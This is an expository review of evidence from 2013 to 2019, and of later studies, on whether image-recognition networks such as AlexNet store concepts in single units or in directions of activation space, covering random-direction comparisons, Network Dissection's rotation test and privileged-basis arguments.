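# Evidence from vision networks, 2013 to 2019, that concepts are encoded in directions rather than single units

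## What it means to store a concept in a unit or in a direction

An image-recognition network is a program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. It computes many thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the answer. Nobody gives these numbers a meaning in advance, so researchers have to find out where among them, if anywhere, the network stores a concept such as "dog" or "wheel".

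A vision network might store a concept in a single unit, whose activation rises when the concept is in the image. Or it might store the concept in a direction, meaning a combination of unit activations, in which case examining units one at a time would reveal only fragments of it. Between 2013 and 2019, several groups tested these possibilities, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different claims, so it helps to separate the claims before looking at the results.

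### Filters, maps and AlexNet

Most of the tests used convolutional networks, in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The sums, arranged by position, form the filter's activation map, which shows roughly where in the photograph the filter responded. Filters in the first layer work on raw pixels and detect edges and patches of colour. Later filters work on the maps of earlier ones and can respond to more complicated patterns.

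The network that comes up most often is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012. It has about 60 million weights, in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. Each filter has 1,728 weights, covering a 3-by-3 window on 192 maps from the fourth layer, and produces a map of 13 by 13 numbers. A pooling step then keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the map to 6 by 6.

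A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output. In a convolutional layer, a unit means one filter together with its whole map, so conv5 has 256 units. To get a single number per filter, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, took the highest value in each 6-by-6 map, which turned every photograph into a list of 256 numbers. This discards where the filter responded, but they found that it reduced accuracy only slightly.

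ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted mainly by the object they show. By 2011 it had about 14 million images in some 22,000 categories, and AlexNet learned from 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The first version of Places, released in 2014, sorts about 2.5 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms. Some of the tests described below use a network of AlexNet's design that learned from Places instead of ImageNet. The choice of collection can affect a test's result, because detecting beds and lamps helps a network name scenes but does little to help it tell terriers apart.

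### Activation space and directions

For a photograph x, conv5 produces 256 numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, written φ(x), in the layer's activation space. This space has one axis for each unit, and these axes form its natural basis.

A direction in this space is a vector v, that is, a list of 256 weights. To read a direction is to project the activation onto it by taking the dot product:

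φ(x) · v = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + v₂₅₆φ₂₅₆(x)

A single unit is a special case of a direction, with one weight set to 1 and the others to 0. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that anyone who inspects units one by one assumes that the units form a "distinguished basis", a set of axes better suited than others for extracting meaning.

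Each filter in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of this layer's outputs, the same operation an analyst uses to measure a direction. A concept that lies along a direction combining several units is therefore as available to the next layer as one that lies along a single unit's axis.

A layer with two units is enough to show this. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B the direction (0, 1). Each concept has its own unit, and a photograph with A at strength 2 and B at strength 1 gives the activation (2, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. A becomes (0.71, 0.71), B becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the same photograph gives

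2 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (0.71, 2.12).

Both units now respond to both concepts. A value of 2.12 in the second unit alone cannot distinguish this photograph from one with A at strength 3 and no B, or the reverse. Both strengths can still be recovered, but the analyst now has to know which directions to project onto. Projecting onto A's direction gives 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, which is 2 up to rounding, and projecting onto B's gives −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 2.12, which is 1. Neither concept affects the other's projection because the two directions are still at right angles.

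The example leaves out AlexNet's ReLU step, which replaces every negative number with zero after the weighted sums. With the original axes, a photograph that contains only B gives (0, 1), and ReLU changes nothing. With the rotated axes, it gives (−0.71, 0.71), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). The projections are then 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, even though the photograph contains no A. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, use the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions, and note that typical activation functions privilege the units in this sense. That gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with units, but it doesn't force them to, since a network can, for instance, add a constant that keeps the relevant values above zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether concepts line up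 with units in trained networks.

### Why researchers read single units

Before 2013, researchers usually studied a network by picking a unit, finding the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. Szegedy and colleagues traced this practice to older computer vision, where engineers designed features by hand and a single coordinate, such as an entry in a colour histogram, had a known meaning.

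The best-known result of this kind is the "cat neuron". In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million still frames from YouTube videos, without labels, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network was not convolutional, meaning it did not reuse the same weights at different positions. They tested every neuron as a detector, trying 20 thresholds on each and keeping the best accuracy. On a test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces, the best neuron for faces classified 81.7% of the images correctly. The best neuron for cat faces reached 74.8% accuracy.

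The cat test had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, so always answering "no cat" would score 64.8%. That constant answer would make 10,000 mistakes, compared with about 7,200 for the cat neuron. The neuron clearly carries information about cats, and the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 66.0%. But it makes too many mistakes to be the place where the network stores "cat". Le and colleagues didn't report whether a combination of neurons would have done better on this test. To recognise ImageNet's 22,000 categories, they put classifiers on the whole top layer, and such a classifier uses a weighted sum of that layer's outputs.

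They said that neuroscience had inspired their search, specifically the idea of the grandmother cell, a nerve cell that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traced the term to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon destroys some 18,000 cells that respond only to a patient's mother. The patient afterwards remembers a red dress but not who wore it, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already made much the same proposal seriously in 1967, and in the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues reported cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively for faces or for hands. Most face cells turned out to be less selective than the theory requires. Gross noted that even the most selective ones usually fire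 for a variety of faces, though more weakly for some, so the identity of a particular face may depend on the pattern of firing across a group of cells.

### The older idea of a distributed code

That alternative had a long history too. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the standard statement of it for artificial networks. A distributed code represents each thing with a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things, whereas a local code uses one unit for each thing.

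The main attraction of distributed representations was efficiency. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a surface. A local code divides the surface into small zones and gives each zone its own unit. Coarse coding uses large overlapping zones instead, so a dot switches on several units at once, and its position must lie in the area where all their zones overlap. *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, a set of course slides by Hinton, replaces one grid of fine cells with three overlapping grids of cells that are three times as wide. If there are 900 fine cells, each coarse grid needs 100 units, so 300 units together locate the dot as precisely as 900 did, although each unit alone is less precise.

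The accuracy gained from larger zones grows quickly with the number of properties recorded. Hinton and colleagues showed that for n units whose zones have radius r in a space of k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius for a feature with six dimensions therefore multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. But the features have to be sparse, because if many dots are present at once, each large zone contains several of them and the pattern can no longer be used to tell which combination is there.

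### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The network stores concepts in directions" can mean any of the following:

1. Units are no easier to read than other directions.
2. A concept needs several units.
3. A unit serves several concepts.
4. There are more concepts than units.

Researchers have not kept these claims separate, partly because they use "distributed" for different combinations of them. Under the 1986 definition, a concept needs several units and a unit serves several concepts. Agrawal and colleagues used the word more narrowly, calling a code distributed if a single feature does not discriminate between classes but a group of features does. Their opposite case was a grandmother-cell filter, which for cats would fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else. A filter can fail that standard by missing some cats, which suggests that the concept needs several units, or by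 also firing for dogs, which suggests that the unit serves several concepts.

A concept can require several units without sharing them with other concepts. For example, three units might each respond to a different group of dog breeds and to nothing else. Detecting "dog" would require all three, but no other concept would use them. A concept can also have several units when one would be enough. The surgeon in Lettvin's story found 18,000 mother cells, but they all responded to the same thing, so any one of them would have sufficed.

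In the dog example, if the list of concepts contained the three groups of breeds but not "dog", the same three units would be a local code. Hinton points out in the slides that every neuron represents something, so every code is local with respect to some description, and that "distributed" describes a relation between the units and a chosen set of concepts. Experiments on the same network can therefore give different results if one uses ImageNet's classes as its concepts and another uses colours and textures.

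In the rotated example, each concept needs both units and each unit serves both concepts, even though there are only two concepts for two units. Bereska and Gavves list this arrangement as one possible explanation of polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They distinguish it from superposition, in which a layer holds more concepts than it has units by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. If 300 concepts each affect at least one of 256 units, some unit must serve at least two of them, but we can't infer from a unit that serves two concepts that the layer holds more concepts than units.

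The claim that units are no easier to read than other directions is a comparison, so it would hold whether all directions in a layer were easy to read or all were unreadable. It can also hold when a few special directions are much easier to read than either the units or a random direction, as two are in the rotated layer.

Each of the tests below bears on only some of these claims. Comparing single units with random directions bears on whether units represent concepts better than other directions do. Counting the filters a class needs gives evidence about whether concepts are spread over several units, but not about whether those filters also work for other classes. Removing a unit can show that several classes depended on it, but a class may be unaffected only because other units carry the same information. The number of concepts in a layer is the hardest to determine with any of these methods,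 because a researcher who starts from a fixed list of labels can find at most the concepts on the list.

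## Reading random directions by their top images

If units are the natural place to look for concepts, random directions should be harder to interpret than units. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested this by applying the usual method for interpreting a unit, looking at the images that activate it most, to random directions. The random directions looked just as meaningful, which suggested that units are not special. But this method may make almost any direction look meaningful.

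### The comparison

In symbols, the usual search for the images that activate unit i most looks for

x′ = argmax φ(x) · eᵢ

over all images x in a set, where eᵢ is the unit's axis. In practice the researcher lays out the top ten or so in a row. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and left the rest alone:

x′ = argmax φ(x) · v

In both cases they searched images that the network had not learned from.

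A random direction is very unlikely to point almost exactly along a single unit's axis. In a layer of n units, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given axis is typically around 1/√n. For the 256 units of conv5, that is about 0.06, or an angle of roughly 86 degrees.

They started with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and printed a captioned row of top images for each of four units and four random directions. They described one unit as sensitive to a "lower round stroke", and its row contained 0s, 5s and 6s. They described one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and nearly every digit in its row was a 5. Another random direction, captioned "lower left loop", had a row of 2s. They then did the same with AlexNet, using ImageNet's validation photographs, and again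 judged that the images in each row belonged together, for both units and random directions.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer. They thought that "the space, rather than the individual units" holds the semantic information, and they doubted that networks give each way images vary its own coordinate.

Szegedy and colleagues supported this with a parallel from language. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had trained a model that represents each word as a vector, and directions in that space captured relations between words. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Szegedy and colleagues noted that these word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so the individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. They called this conclusion similar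 to their own but even stronger.

Word vectors show that a direction can carry meaning without any unit carrying it, but not that this happens in a network like AlexNet. The word-vector model works with dot products between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so training doesn't favor any one set of axes. The same argument doesn't apply to AlexNet, because its ReLU step gives it a privileged basis.

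Some readers accepted the result. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) concluded from it that searching for meaningful features does not necessarily produce more meaningful images than searching for arbitrary ones. Offert thought it was even more obvious with word vectors that meaning is spread over a whole space.

The comparison was informal, though. Szegedy and colleagues didn't score how coherent each row was, and they didn't report having anyone rate the rows without knowing which ones came from units. They also didn't say how many directions they had drawn or how they chose which to print, so a reader can't tell whether four out of four directions were readable or four out of forty. And a row of ten images covers only the top 0.1% of MNIST's 10,000 test images. They acknowledged part of this problem, noting that the analysis does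 not explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

### Why almost any direction can pass

The following is a possible explanation of the result, not something Szegedy and colleagues found, and the numbers are invented to show the mechanism.

MNIST's test set has ten classes with roughly 1,000 images each. In the later layers of a trained network, images of the same class tend to lie close together, because the network has to separate the classes there. Projecting the images' activations onto a random direction v gives each class its own average projection. These ten averages might, for example, have a standard deviation of 3, while the projections within each class have a standard deviation of 1.

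The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the second largest lies 1.00 above it. So the leading class averages about 4.6 on v and the runner-up about 3.0. The ten highest images of the leading class all lie above about 7.0. An image of the runner-up class would have to be four standard deviations above its own class average to rank among them, which happens about once in 30,000 images. With 1,000 images in the class, the chance that at least one ranks that high is roughly 3%.

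The top ten images will therefore nearly always show a single class, and v will appear to detect that class. The gap between the two leading classes varies between directions, and when it is as small as 0.5, about two of the top ten images come from the runner-up. Even so, a person could easily caption the top images for most random directions.

The caption would still be wrong. A detector for the leading class that used v with a threshold of 3.8, halfway between the two class averages, would miss 21% of that class and wrongly accept 21% of the runner-up, errors that the top ten images don't show.

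This requires only that the layer's classes are well separated. Projecting onto a random direction of length 1 divides the squared distance between any two points by n on average, whether or not they belong to the same class. The projections therefore tend to preserve the layer's ratio of spread between classes to spread within them. If classes are three times as spread out as the images within them, a random direction will show roughly the same ratio. The clusters don't have to be the labelled classes, since any tight group of similar photographs would do.

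A random direction's top images can all show the same concept even when individual units encode all the concepts. Suppose a layer has 100 units and a perfectly local code, so that each image contains one concept and activates only that concept's unit, at strength 10. Let v be a direction with 100 random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. An image of concept k then projects to 10 times v's weight for unit k, so the top images all show the concept whose unit has the largest weight, typically around 2.5. These images look as consistent as the unit's own top images, although v is about 75 degrees from the unit's axis and responds almost as strongly to the concept with the next-largest weight (about 21, compared with 25). Interpreting v as the direction for the top concept would be a mistake, but the top images don't reveal this.

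We would expect to see the rows of images that Szegedy and colleagues printed whether meaning were spread evenly over the whole space or every concept had its own unit.

### Later checks on top examples

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) made the comparison quantitatively, using annotators and text instead of images. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of activations. The researchers fed it sentences from four collections of text and looked at which sentences most activated each unit of the final layer. For one unit, the top sentences in each of three collections suggested a confident description, but the three descriptions were incompatible. Annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections, whereas anyone using only one collection would have seen a single concept.

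In the random-direction control, annotators looked at sets of sentences without knowing where each set came from, and reported whether they saw a pattern. They found one in 80% of the sets for 25 units, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The low rate for randomly chosen sentences shows that the annotators weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere. The top sentences for a random direction do have something in common, but that isn't evidence that the direction means anything.

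The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. If we count each set as one observation, the difference between 80% and 82% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so this experiment could miss a somewhat higher readability in BERT's units than in its random directions. It does show that random directions succeed about as often as units, which makes the units' 80% success rate less impressive than it sounds by itself.

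Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the shape of the activation space. Different collections of text occupy different regions, and nearby sentences tend to be alike, so the far end of almost any direction contains similar sentences. People's readiness to find patterns also contributes. This finding resembles the cluster explanation above and makes that explanation more plausible for images, but it doesn't establish it for AlexNet.

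There is less evidence for image networks. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported that random directions in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than units. Their result falls between that of Szegedy and colleagues and that of the rotation test by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, which found units readable more often. They didn't give the rates, and they hand-picked the random directions they showed for being interpretable.

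In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judge with a formula. They scored a direction by the average similarity between its top five images, as measured by another network. This removes the influence of the rater's imagination but doesn't make the test stricter, since the meaningless direction in the ten-class example would score very well. They also had a program guess which of two images activates a unit or direction more, given the images that activate it strongly. Its accuracy fell for both units and other directions when they used less extreme images.

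Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much the top images fail to show about a direction. They studied directions found in two recent vision networks by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. They showed an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, the top images for a direction, with the active regions marked, and asked which of two new photographs would activate that direction more. Random guessing would get 50%. The model got 61% to 67% right on three collections of bird and car photographs, and 72% to 75% on ImageNet. Adding images with low activations raised the bird and car scores to between 68% and 73%, but raised the ImageNet scores by only about two points.

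These questions were hard because Gu and colleagues chose pairs of photographs that the network represents similarly overall but that differ sharply on the direction being tested. Even so, a judge who had seen a direction's top images was wrong about a third of the time on birds and cars. A direction's top images can all show the same bird without showing whether the direction responds to the feathers' colour, their pattern or the pattern's density.

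Top examples also can't show which relevant inputs a direction fails to respond to. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for such failures in a language model by having another model write new texts that resembled the ones activating a learned direction. Of 1,347 directions that had scored well for interpretability, 82 (6%) responded to at most half of the new texts, so this failure seems to affect a minority of directions that otherwise look good. Poor imitation doesn't explain the failures, because human raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the direction indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

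Some researchers avoid photographs and have a program construct an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. This removes the dependence on a particular collection of photographs, but constructed images can mislead too. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose constructed image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour also activated the unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) rewired a network so that its constructed images showed whatever they chose, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 percentage points. They also found that ordinary networks process constructed images very differently from natural ones.

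### The control that a unit reading needs

The 2013 comparison leaves open whether units are easier to read than other directions, but it undermines a large body of earlier work. Finding that a unit's top images all show wheels isn't enough to show that the unit has anything to do with wheels. Such readings need a control in which people judge rows of top images from both units and random directions in the same layer, without knowing which is which. All the top images should come from the same collection. The judges should also see rows of randomly chosen images, to measure how often they find patterns where there are none.

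The control also has to be large enough. If 80% of units and 70% of random directions are readable, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 300 of each. That is more than the 256 units in conv5 and far more than the few rows that usually fit in a figure.

Random controls can still score almost as well as trained models on tests of interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

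A more demanding approach tests a description on the full range of images, not only the top ones. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue for measuring the correlation, over all images, between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. In the ten-class example, this would show that a description based on v's top images is inadequate, because several other classes also project high on v. They estimate that labelling every image for one description of one unit would cost about $600 with three raters per image, but choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings more carefully reduced the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720.

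Neither remedy shows that the network uses what the unit detects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that top examples reveal what an activation correlates with, not what causes it. A unit could respond only to wheels, outperform every random direction in the layer, and still have no effect on whether the network recognises a car.

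## Rotating the axes to see whether units are special

Comparing units fairly with random directions requires a score that covers every image and doesn't rely on a person to spot patterns. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised one in *Network Dissection* and applied it to a layer of AlexNet before and after randomly rotating the layer's axes. After a full rotation, they could detect 80% fewer concepts.

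### Scoring units against labelled pixels

The score relies on Broden, an image dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, although scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

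The procedure treats each unit as a candidate detector for every concept in turn:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
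3. Measure how well the mask overlaps with each concept, using intersection over union (IoU).
4. Call the unit a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.
5. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector. This is the layer's number of unique detectors, so ten units that all detect trees add only one.

In symbols, the score of unit k for concept c is

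IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where Mₖ(x) is the unit's mask on image x, L_c(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over images, but skip those with no labels of the same type as c. An image that nobody labelled for materials can't show whether a unit detects wood.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a mask and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 to pass, so more than 90% of the mask can lie outside the concept. The cut-off is still well above chance, since a randomly placed mask covering 0.5% of the pixels would score below 0.005 on average, whatever the concept's size. A "detector" is therefore a unit with a clear statistical link to a concept, but its mask may be a poor guide to where the concept is. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in each network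 but not the networks' ranking.

The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits the scores of very common concepts. If a colour covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, even a mask that lies entirely inside it can't have an intersection over union above 0.04.

To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues paid people on an online marketplace to judge units in an AlexNet trained on Places. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. Bau and colleagues counted 194 of the 256 conv5 units as interpretable because raters accepted descriptions that people had written for them earlier. For these units, raters judged 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human-written ones.

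Raters' agreement with the automatic labels varied with the kind of concept. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported that raters accepted 75% of the labels for conv5's object units but only 39% for its texture units. Raters accepted 37% of all labels in the first layer, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns detected there.

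This check shows that the labels usually fit a unit's strongest responses. But the raters didn't judge random directions, so the comparison between units and random directions relies on the IoU scores.

### Rotating conv5

Bau and colleagues considered two explanations for interpretable units. The first was that most directions are interpretable, so individual units are too. They treated this as the default, since Szegedy and colleagues had found no difference between units and random combinations of units. The second was that interpretable directions are unusual, and that training converges on a basis that aligns them with the units.

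To decide between these possibilities, they drew a random orthogonal matrix Q for the 256 units of conv5. Q is a 256-by-256 table of numbers whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They filled a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then made its rows perpendicular, which gives every possible rotation an equal chance.

At each position in the activation maps, multiplying the 256 activations by Q produces 256 new numbers. Each is a weighted sum of all the original activations and measures the activation along one random direction. The new numbers also form maps, so Bau and colleagues could score each map the same way they scored a unit's, with its own 0.5% threshold.

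The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If concepts appeared in most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts had detectors, but not how many.

They also rotated the layer gradually. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 turns, each in its own plane and through its own angle. Performing only a fraction α of every turn gives a partial rotation, written Q^α, with α = 0 for the original units and α = 1 for the full rotation. For a typical random Q, a new axis lies about 20 degrees from its original unit at α = 0.2 and about 50 degrees away at α = 0.5. The number of unique detectors declined as α increased. We would expect this decline if the units lie near meaningful directions and each further turn moves the axes away from those directions.

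### Why the outputs stay the same

The rotation might seem to damage the layer, which would make the loss of detectors unsurprising. But it loses no information. Let f(x) be the output of conv5 and g the rest of the network, so that the network's answer is g(f(x)). After the rotation, the layer's output is r = Qf(x). Swapping the rows and columns of Q gives a matrix Qᵀ that exactly undoes the rotation. Now define a new upper half of the network that first applies this inverse:

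g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

For every photograph x, g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). In the two-unit example from the first section, the rotated network turns (2, 1) into (0.71, 2.12), then back into (2, 1) before the next step. It therefore gives the same answers as the original network, with the same confidence.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use rotated activations without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that classified Places photographs with 50.3% accuracy and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with randomly rotated ones, so the rotation made almost no difference to learning.

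A network's accuracy doesn't show whether its individual units are interpretable. Two networks can be equally accurate, or even give identical answers, while one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

Training choices can also make a network's units less readable without making the network less accurate. Bau and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's activations during training. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for the standard version, but it had significantly fewer detectors. They suspected that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes while learning. This seems doubtful to the extent that batch normalization rescales each unit separately, which isn't a rotation. ResNet, a much deeper network that also uses batch normalization, had the most unique detectors of any design they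 compared, although it has far more units than AlexNet in the layer they tested.

### Repeating the rotation

Because a single random matrix might give an unusual result, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on a later version of Places with 365 kinds of scene and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell substantially in both. It fell further in the Places network, which they attributed to that network starting with more interpretable units.

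So the result doesn't depend on one matrix or one collection of photographs, though all three networks share AlexNet's design.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit for each of several concepts with the best rotated direction for the same concept. For most concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and more convincing top images. But the top images for the rotated "head" direction looked highly consistent, and only the IoU, measured over the whole of Broden, showed that it was a worse match than the unit.

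### How ReLU makes units special

The rotation test doesn't explain why units should differ from other directions. They wouldn't have to in a network that computed only weighted sums. If the next layer has weights W, we could rotate this layer's activations by Q and replace W with WQᵀ, and the new network would have the same design and the same outputs.

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so it breaks this symmetry except for rotations that only reorder the units. This gives the layer its privileged basis. The outputs in the rotation test were still identical because the inverse rotation restored the original activations before the network used them, so all of the network's ReLUs still acted along the original axes.

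Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned this idea into a theorem about when two networks must share the same axes. Their argument for ReLU networks goes roughly as follows:

- ReLU leaves a kink in a unit's output at the point where its input crosses zero.
- The kink carries through to the weighted sums in the next layer, as long as that layer gives the unit some weight.
- Suppose that two networks' activations, before ReLU, match up to a linear map (plus a constant) at two successive layers. Such a map can stretch or tilt the activations, but if it loses no information, it can't remove a kink.
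- The kinks must therefore occur for the same inputs in both networks. This forces each unit that produces a kink in one network to have a counterpart in the other, with the same activation up to scaling.

This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that some inputs take the unit above zero, others take it below, and a later layer responds to it. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by how many such units any successful network of a given design needs. The harder the task by this measure, the more axes the two networks must share. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of the result for networks that match imperfectly, as real ones do.

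The theorem implies that units are special, but not that people can understand what they represent. Two networks could share every axis even if none of the axes matched a concept people have a word for. Finding out whether a privileged axis detects lamps, for example, still takes experiments, and experiments with Broden can test only for the concepts on its list.

### Matching units without a list of concepts

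More recent experiments avoid the list by comparing networks with each other. If axes are arbitrary, independently trained networks might represent the same information, but nothing would make them divide it among their units in the same way. In that case, rotating one network's axes wouldn't make its units any less similar to the other's.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this by pairing the units of two networks to maximize the average correlation between partners. When the networks had different numbers of units, a unit could split its match among several partners. They then rotated one network's axes step by step, as in the 2017 test, and recomputed the best pairing after each step.

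The match grew worse as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for networks with the same design but different random starting weights, for two different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of small photographs. The result extends the case for privileged axes beyond AlexNet and beyond named concepts. But matching above chance doesn't mean that networks have identical units, and Khosla and Williams described the axes only as similar.

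In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found consistent axes across networks with different designs and training goals, across individual brains, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. They also found that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream neurons.

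Training experiments provide some evidence that such axes help a network perform its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to classify photographs while pushing one layer's units either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

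This is weaker evidence for ReLU's role than it may appear, because the similarity measure Srivastava and colleagues used depends on what a layer represents as a whole as well as on how it divides this among its units. Pushing a network away from a good reference could therefore reduce accuracy by making it represent less useful information, even if the choice of axes didn't matter. Separating these effects would require networks that differed from the reference only by a rotation.

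### What beating random directions leaves open

The 2017 result is good evidence that units are easier to interpret than random directions, at least for AlexNet's conv5 and the concepts in Broden. It doesn't establish that units are the easiest directions to interpret, because random directions are a weak comparison: each one mixes all 256 units.

Suppose every concept in the layer had a direction spread equally over four units, so that no concept had a unit of its own. The cosine between a concept's direction and each of its four units would be 0.5, while the best of 256 randomly rotated axes would typically reach only about 0.19. Units would probably match concepts much better than the rotated axes, even though the right combinations of four units would match them much better still. The two explanations that Bau and colleagues tested leave out this possibility, in which the meaningful directions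 are special but lie between the units.

In language models, units match across models slightly better than random directions do, but much worse than the best directions. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched units between 12 models and rotated the axes in the same gradual way. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. For every model, the best rotation they found gave substantially better matches than the original axes. The layers they studied don't apply a ReLU or similar function to each unit, which may be one reason the units' advantage over random directions was so small.

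According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of vision networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language networks do. "Best" here means the closest match with another system's units or responses. If two vision networks mixed the same concepts in the same way, their units could match almost perfectly even though every unit was hard to interpret. A rotation also produces only as many directions as there are units, all at right angles, while later searches for better directions allow more directions and other angles.

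The size of the drop also depends on how many concepts are present at once, so the 80% figure does not mean that units hold 80% of the concepts. In the earlier example of a layer of 100 units, each concept has its own unit. Suppose that one concept is present at each position, all concepts are equally common, and activation strengths barely vary. For a random direction, nearly all of the top 0.5% of positions would then show the concept with the largest weight, giving an IoU of about 0.5, far above the cut-off. Some of the 100 directions would pick the same concept as others, leaving about 63 unique detectors. The count would therefore fall by only about 37%, even though units hold all of the concepts.

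The same example shows that the number of unique detectors can fall even when every rotated direction still detects something. Counting distinct concepts makes sense for measuring how much of Broden a layer covers. But a lower count can mean either that some directions detect nothing or that several detect the same concept, so it doesn't directly measure the share of directions that are readable.

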